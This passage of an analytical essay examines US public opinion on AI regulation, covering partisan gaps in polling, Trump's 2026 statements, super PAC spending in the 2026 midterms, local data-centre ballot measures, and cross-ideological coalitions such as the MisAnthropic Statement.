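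Questions about regulation can produce a large partisan gap or none. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Democrats were 29 points more likely than Republicans to say the government was not doing enough. But *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. People can answer the first question by judging the Trump administration, while the second is only about a rule. The institute campaigns for AI safety and chose the questions, but a biased question would normally raise support in both parties, so bias doesn't easily explain why they agreed.

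### How AI compares with climate change

AI is still much less partisan than climate change. In a 2020 Yale poll cited by the Law & Public Policy Blog, climate change ranked third among voting issues for liberal Democrats and 29th for conservative Republicans. In Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, the sociologist Aaron McCright called climate change "immediately polarizing" and compared it to abortion.

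AI seems to divide people along party lines less than other industries do, even when the question is about the environment. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reports a 2025 poll on the environmental effects of several industries. Democrats were more concerned about all of them, but the partisan gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

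Independents usually fall between the two parties on a thoroughly partisan issue, but on some questions about AI they do not. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, favourable opinions of AI outnumbered unfavourable ones by 17 points among Republicans and by 2 among Democrats, while unfavourable opinions led by 8 points among independents. In the Wisconsin survey, independents were also marginally the most likely to see a risk. On whether the risks are "very serious", however, they fell between the parties. If they also do so on other questions, AI will look more like an ordinary partisan issue.

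The climate research also suggests a test. Researchers could give people a short quiz about AI and compare the partisan gap in attitudes to AI among high scorers and low scorers. If AI is following the same pattern as climate change, the gap should be wider among high scorers.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls from September 2026 disagree about which party has the advantage.

- **Democrats ahead:** Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters.
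- **Republicans slightly ahead:** a New York Times/Siena poll reported by Axios gave Republicans a small lead.
- **Neither ahead:** in AP-NORC's poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Another 39% trusted neither, and the remaining 17% or so trusted both equally.

The AP-NORC result helps to explain the others. Its 2-point difference is well within the margin of error, and 56% of respondents didn't pick a party. If a pollster made those people choose and they split 55 to 45 for the Democrats, the Democratic lead would grow to nearly 8 points. If they split 55 to 45 for the Republicans, the Republicans would lead by nearly 4. A slight lean among people with no real preference could therefore produce either result, and that lean might depend on the wording or on which questions came before.

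Rasmussen's figure may also reflect the Democrats' general popularity at the time. Rasmussen had them 8 points ahead in its midterm forecast and leading on national security, which suggests that many voters were unhappy with Republicans on most issues. A pollster would have to compare a party's lead on AI with its lead on other issues to show that it has an advantage on AI itself.

Party loyalty on AI is weaker than the theory of elite cues might suggest. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better, and roughly 3 in 10 of each trusted neither party. People who don't trust their party on a subject have less reason to adopt its position.

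### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

President Trump's statements about AI varied between September and November 2026, making those months a natural test of whether voters take cues from political leaders. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

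His position on whether AI is dangerous changed more than his position on regulation. If Republicans' views closely follow his, they should have become less worried after 14 September and more worried in November, while their support for strict regulation should have stayed low throughout.

Three polls took place within two weeks of the "hoax" remark. The Economist/YouGov poll, which began four days later, found that 29% of Republicans still called AI's risks very serious. The AP-NORC poll, which began ten days after the remark, found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Rasmussen found that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, compared with 61% in March, a difference within the margin of error. Many Republicans evidently did not believe that the danger was invented, or at least did not change their other opinions to match.

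These polls can't rule out that the remark had an effect, because none has a published party breakdown from just before 14 September. Republican worry might have been higher at the start of the month. No pollster seems to have published party breakdowns for the same question from both before and after the November statements, so nobody can yet say whether Republicans' views changed when Trump softened his.

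Small changes in opinion would be hard to detect. If each wave of a poll includes about 450 Republicans and 29% of them are very worried, that share has to change by about 6 points between waves before chance is an unlikely explanation. Weighting raises that threshold. A pollster could combine several weekly surveys from before and after a statement, but other AI news from those weeks could also have affected opinion.

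Republicans were also hearing conflicting cues. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has been among the loudest Republican supporters of state-level AI regulation (Mills and Curi, 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*). Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A Republican who worried about AI in September could find respected people who agreed, which would weaken the effect of anything the president said.

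Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough. In an AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, while 67% disapproved.

### The Democrats' plans for 2028

Leading Democrats have started to campaign on AI. Mills and Curi describe an analysis of 21 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The research firm Upswing examined nearly 30,000 of their X posts and 3,868 of their press releases from 1 January to 15 October 2026. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases, where technology became the second most common topic after jobs and the economy.

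The analysis counted mentions of technology in general, not just AI. The most common topics were data centres and banning phones in schools, and the second has little to do with AI. Upswing did the analysis for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation and so has an interest in politicians thinking the subject wins votes. Still, Democrats have also proposed laws. Mills and Curi mention measures on model transparency and "kill switches", and a draft resolution by House Democrats against bailing out AI companies if the market crashes.

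So far, these politicians seem to be following public opinion more than leading it. Democratic voters had already become much more worried about AI by mid-2025, before the surge in posts, which is probably why Democratic politicians took up the issue. Rishi Bharwani, Reset Tech's US director, told Axios that AI was initially a "jump ball" that either party could have won.

That could change before 2028. If Democratic candidates attack AI companies for two years while a Republican president defends them, voters who now have only vague opinions will learn which position belongs to which party. If voters take cues from party leaders, the gap between Democrats and Republicans should then widen, particularly among people who follow politics. The emphasis on data centres may also widen it, because it connects AI with energy and the environment, where the parties are already far apart. A Republican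 who fears that humans will lose control of AI might be less receptive to a message that sounds like environmentalism.

The Republican position is less settled. Mills and Curi describe Republicans as caught between worried voters and Trump's enthusiasm for the industry, and some are distancing themselves from him. If the next Republican nominee is more cautious about AI than Trump, the gap could shrink or reverse again.

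### What experiments could show

The most direct test of elite cues would be to describe the same AI policy to everyone, such as mandatory safety tests before release, and randomly vary who is said to support it. Some participants would read that Trump supports it, others that Democratic leaders do, and others would see no names. Any difference between the groups would be due to the endorsement. Since 72% of Republicans support such tests when no politician is mentioned, about 350 Republicans per version would give a good chance of detecting a 10-point fall in support.

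Experiments of exactly this kind on AI are hard to find, but two others come close. In *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023), participants saw charts of support for nine gun policies and then gave their own opinions. Some charts showed only support among all American adults, and others also showed support by party. Participants' opinions shifted towards those of the groups they saw, which can push the parties further apart. If the same happens with AI, headlines about the partisan gap may help widen it, even when no politician has said anything.

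The other experiment was about how parties use AI, not about their policies. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested whether partisans would excuse their own side and condemn the other. Researchers told Americans about parties using AI in their campaigns, sometimes to deceive voters. Hearing about deceptive uses made people more supportive of stopping AI development, but did not significantly damage the party's popularity among its supporters or its opponents. Partisans didn't seem to apply a double standard, though perhaps only because AI mattered too little to change anyone's view of a party.

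One of the study's samples was 1,477 people who liked the Republicans much more than the Democrats. Asked in 2024 whether AI regulation should focus on safety or innovation, on a scale from 1 (strongly on safety) to 7 (strongly on innovation), they averaged 3.1, and 41% agreed that powerful AI should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being. Some had just read about AI being used deceptively, which may have made their answers more cautious. Even so, the sample leaned towards safety, so Republican voters have not always favoured acceleration.

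### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries suggests that AI doesn't have to divide the left from the right. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries and found no significant link between ideology and support for regulation. Elite cues offer a simple explanation, because voters have no party line to follow where the main parties say similar things about AI. The result is harder to explain through cultural cognition, since people everywhere differ in how much they value equality, authority and individual freedom.

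There is some evidence that political division over AI extends beyond the United States. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America. According to the study, politicians could easily exploit these differences. If Canadians divide as Americans do, Trump can't be the whole explanation, because Canadian parties have their own leaders and most Canadians have no reason to take cues from him.

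## Which coalitions the evidence makes possible

Worry about AI crosses party lines and extends to people with very different temperaments, jobs and levels of education. A broad alliance to restrict AI is therefore conceivable, though people who share the worry may not want the same laws.

The optimistic case for a bipartisan coalition rests on large majorities in both parties. In Anthropic's late-2025 survey, 79% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, as did a majority in every state. Job loss was the most common fear in both parties (67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans). Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government. On these figures, a candidate of either party could promise to regulate AI companies and expect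 most voters to approve.

The pessimistic case is that these majorities would split over any actual legislation. People worry about jobs, children, extinction, power bills and the behaviour of technology firms, and a measure that addresses one of these concerns may not address the others. Although Anthropic's respondents could each pick three steps that would best ensure AI serves humanity, no step reached 50%. Making companies legally liable for harm was chosen by 47%, putting safety before growth by 44%, independent watchdogs by 29% and slowing development by 27%.

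A right to sue, the most popular of these remedies, helps someone whom a chatbot has defrauded, but it does little about the gravest fear, human extinction, because no one would survive to sue. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, called existing liability law inadequate for existential risk at a post-election discussion described by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

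Fear for jobs, the most common fear, could evidently unite people who have little else in common. At the same event, Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said that young union members in Michigan were anxious about the careers they were starting, and Persily had heard much the same from programmers at Stanford. But Mamo didn't think anyone had a robust set of policies to offer them.

### Two statements and what they left out

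In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and strong public support for doing so. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who worked in the Obama and Biden White Houses.

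The signatories agreed that nobody should build superintelligence yet. Their statement didn't specify who would enforce the ban, what to do if another country ignored it, or how anyone would measure scientific consensus. It also didn't cover the AI that people already use. A nationalist who resents technology billionaires and a scientist who fears losing control of AI can both sign such a statement, but they might well disagree about an international treaty to enforce the ban.

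A year later, the Center for AI Safety assembled an even more unusual alliance. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

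The signers included Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, as did Tim Estes, who chairs the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that had just spent heavily on Republican Senate candidates. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

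The statement's wording helps explain how they could all sign it. It accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can take to mean rules that would burden Anthropic's smaller competitors, and a safety campaigner can take to mean rules too weak to restrain Anthropic. The center's own announcement is more specific. According to Constantin, it accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which fits the second reading.

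The statement also proposes no policy. It asks people to reject Anthropic's "attempt to amass power", which could mean backing stricter laws, backing more open competition or just not buying the shares. Verdon and Soares could hardly have agreed on a law about how fast companies may develop AI.

The two statements suggest a trade-off between the breadth of a coalition and the substance of its demands. The 2025 statement made a definite demand that accelerationists could not sensibly support, while the 2026 statement attracted them but demanded almost nothing. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they give little reason to expect a coalition as broad as the 2026 one to write legislation.

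Such alliances also may not last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three of his colleagues signed the center's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Three years later, the center was campaigning against their company. Amodei had not necessarily changed his mind about the danger, because people who agree that AI could cause extinction can still disagree about whether a company that shares this worry should build it.

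### Data centres

Far more people have opposed data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, than were involved in either statement. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones 2026, Gallup) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their own area, including 48% who strongly opposed it.

People might object to a data centre near them without wanting fewer overall, so a question about national limits is more informative than one about local sites. In July 2026, AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute asked 3,424 adults about such limits, combining a random panel with opt-in respondents. About 6 in 10 supported limiting the number of new data centres, including most Democrats and most Republicans (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

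The same survey shows that the alliance might split along party lines over the environment. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats drove much of this increase. About two-thirds of them were highly concerned, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. Roughly 8 in 10 Democrats wanted to make data centres use clean energy, but so did 56% of Republicans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see benefits in data centres.

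Other polls from that summer describe the trend differently. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reports that opposition to nearby data centres had grown since January among voters of every political leaning. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) describes attitudes as increasingly polarised over the same six months. Both can be true if opposition grew in every political group but fastest among Democrats.

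Politicians are further apart than voters. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports average scores on data centres of 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. If voters take cues from their leaders, they could eventually divide too.

Local alliances against data centres were still forming in November 2026. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in that month's midterm elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. According to Persily, the places that voted for restrictions didn't differ much by party. These contests weren't a random sample of America, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where someone has already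 organised, but 40 wins out of 41 are hard to explain by selection alone.

The winners agreed to keep data centres out or make them harder to build, but they did not have to share a reason. Some voters cared about electricity bills or water, while people in one pollster's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would increase surveillance. Mamo thought that many voters felt the world was slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

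These measures also don't limit how AI companies use the computers they already have. A company that can't build in one county can build in the next and train the same model there. Opposition would slow AI development only if so many places blocked construction that computing power became scarce, and state-level action is still rare. Mills and Curi note that legislators had proposed bans in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states, but only New York had passed a moratorium by late October.

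### Money in the 2026 midterms

Campaigners on both sides also tried to win elections with super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two rival networks.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave the same amount. Public First (not the London polling company of the same name) wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that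 the money did not go to elections. This makes Anthropic an ally of one group of safety campaigners, though another group campaigns against it.

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

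The next table shows some of the more competitive general-election races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the money went to the candidates' earlier primaries.

| Race | Candidate | AI-related support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1–4.8 million, mostly or entirely from industry-backed groups | Lost |
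| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 from Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 from Leading the Future | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 from Public First | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 from Public First | Lost |
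| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | $977,000 from a committee focused on AI regulation | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $270,000 from Public First | Won |

A candidate's party predicts these results better than the source of the money. The Democrat won all six contests between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever side of the AI debate had spent money on the race. (Ricketts faced an independent.) Democrats won control of Congress that night, so Republicans backed by AI money might have lost anyway.

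In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats. That is plausible in South Carolina, where Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". But an unpopular president and high prices would have produced similar results without any anger about AI. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare districts that were alike except for a dispute over a data centre.

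We can learn even less from the industry's success rate in other races. White notes that most of the seats where AI and cryptocurrency groups spent money were safe, so their candidates were always going to win. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Giving money to a certain winner may still earn some goodwill when Congress writes a bill.

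Both networks have one arm for each party, which lets them ignore the parties' other disagreements but also limits their appeal. A Democrat who wants strict AI rules may not want to support a network that spent $857,000 trying to defeat a Democratic congressman in a year when control of the House was at stake. Rouhandeh's figures suggest that spending has already begun to divide along party lines. Groups that promote AI spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Sceptical groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

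### How much AI weighs in a vote

Few people seem to choose candidates because of AI. According to Mills, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found after the midterms that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

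These questions probably understate AI's importance. Somebody who expects AI to take their job may well answer "the economy", and somebody angry about a data centre may answer "the cost of living". When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. But if AI matters to voters mainly as part of the economy, a candidate can win them over by promising cheaper electricity, without mentioning safety tests.

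Low priority gives an advantage to any minority that cares more. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 69% of likely voters wanted the government to review advanced models before release and 19% wanted it to help companies develop AI quickly. Suppose that 1% of the first group would change their vote over the issue. That comes to 0.69% of the electorate. The second group could match it if

0.69 / 19 ≈ 3.6%

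of its members would do the same. A politician who thought that people who favour speed were four times as likely to vote on the issue would have an electoral reason to side with them, even though they are outnumbered by more than three to one.

Safety campaigners can benefit in the same way, because the few people who would vote or donate out of fear of extinction could have more influence than the far larger number who tell pollsters they are "somewhat concerned".

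Money is distributed even more unevenly than attention. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave Leading the Future $75 million, nearly as much as all the AI super PACs spent on the 68 races. The midterms suggest that spending on this scale can't reliably get friendly candidates elected in close races. It may still persuade politicians to avoid the subject, which election results can't show.

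Local ballot measures work differently because they put a single question to everyone who votes. A resident who ranks data centres thirteenth among her concerns can vote against one without compromising on the twelve she ranks higher. This probably explains why AI's opponents won almost every local measure on the same day that AI was the least important reason for choosing a candidate. A concern that many people share but few rank highly is more effective in referendums than in elections for legislators, and the United States has no national referendums.

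### Do the fears compete?

An alliance between people who fear extinction and people who fear for their jobs would be difficult if each fear drew attention away from the other. Critics of existential-risk campaigns have long argued that talk of extinction distracts the public from biased algorithms, misinformation and other current harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or described its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about various risks.

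The doomsday headlines raised people's concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk usually accompanies concern about others. Rafe and colleagues' survey supports this, since the people most alarmed about one problem tended to be alarmed about nearly all the others.

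Random assignment makes the experiments good evidence about how people react to headlines, but the distraction argument is partly about how institutions divide limited resources. Participants can rate every risk as very concerning on a questionnaire, whereas a legislature has limited hours, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both extinction research and studying bias. A stricter test would make participants divide a fixed sum between causes or choose which of two bills Congress should debate first. Testing whether legislators get distracted would require records of what they worked on.

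The public's reaction matters most for building an alliance, though, and it is encouraging because campaigners can mention extinction without losing people who care about jobs. It is less certain whether mentioning it helps them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have failed to produce lasting action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with employment, relationships and mental health. People who feel concerned after reading a message won't necessarily join a campaign, so this evidence is more useful for choosing a slogan than for predicting whether a movement will form.

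A campaign that recruits people with a message about jobs may attract people who want a jobs policy. If Congress passed generous support for laid-off workers, many of them might be satisfied and leave, while the people who fear extinction would have gained nothing.

### Who is missing

The people who build AI are poorly placed to represent the public in these arguments. Most are men, and they are much more favourable to AI than other people. They also decide how much testing is enough and which harms to test for, long before any legislature does. If these decisions depend on how much risk the developers personally find acceptable, companies will tend to accept more risk than the public would.

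Hiring more women would be a weak remedy, because gender only slightly improves predictions of experts' views. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to be good for the country. Guessing "positive" for every man and "not positive" for every woman would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing "positive" for everyone. Among the general public, knowing someone's gender wouldn't improve the guesses at all, because most men and most women did not expect a positive effect.

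The average attitudes of men and women are a poor basis for choosing who should speak for them. A company could recruit equal numbers of each and still hire only enthusiasts, because people who dislike AI seldom apply to build it. Employing more women might still help companies notice problems that worry female experts more than male experts, such as bias and the misuse of data.

The critics have a similar problem. Judging by their names, only about 10 of the 92 signers on the MisAnthropic Statement's website are women, although women in the general public are more worried about AI than men. Many of the others are professors or heads of organisations. The list includes writers and artists' advocates, but nobody identified as a nurse, truck driver or clerical worker. It may not resemble the 1,000 or so people who signed, because such lists feature prominent signers to attract attention. But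 it suggests that worried people outside universities and campaign groups have few well-known representatives of their own.

Developers could reasonably reply that representing the public is the government's job, but in Anthropic's survey only 20% of Americans trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%. An expert regulator might therefore be more acceptable than either companies or politicians, provided it didn't recruit all of its experts from the companies it regulated.
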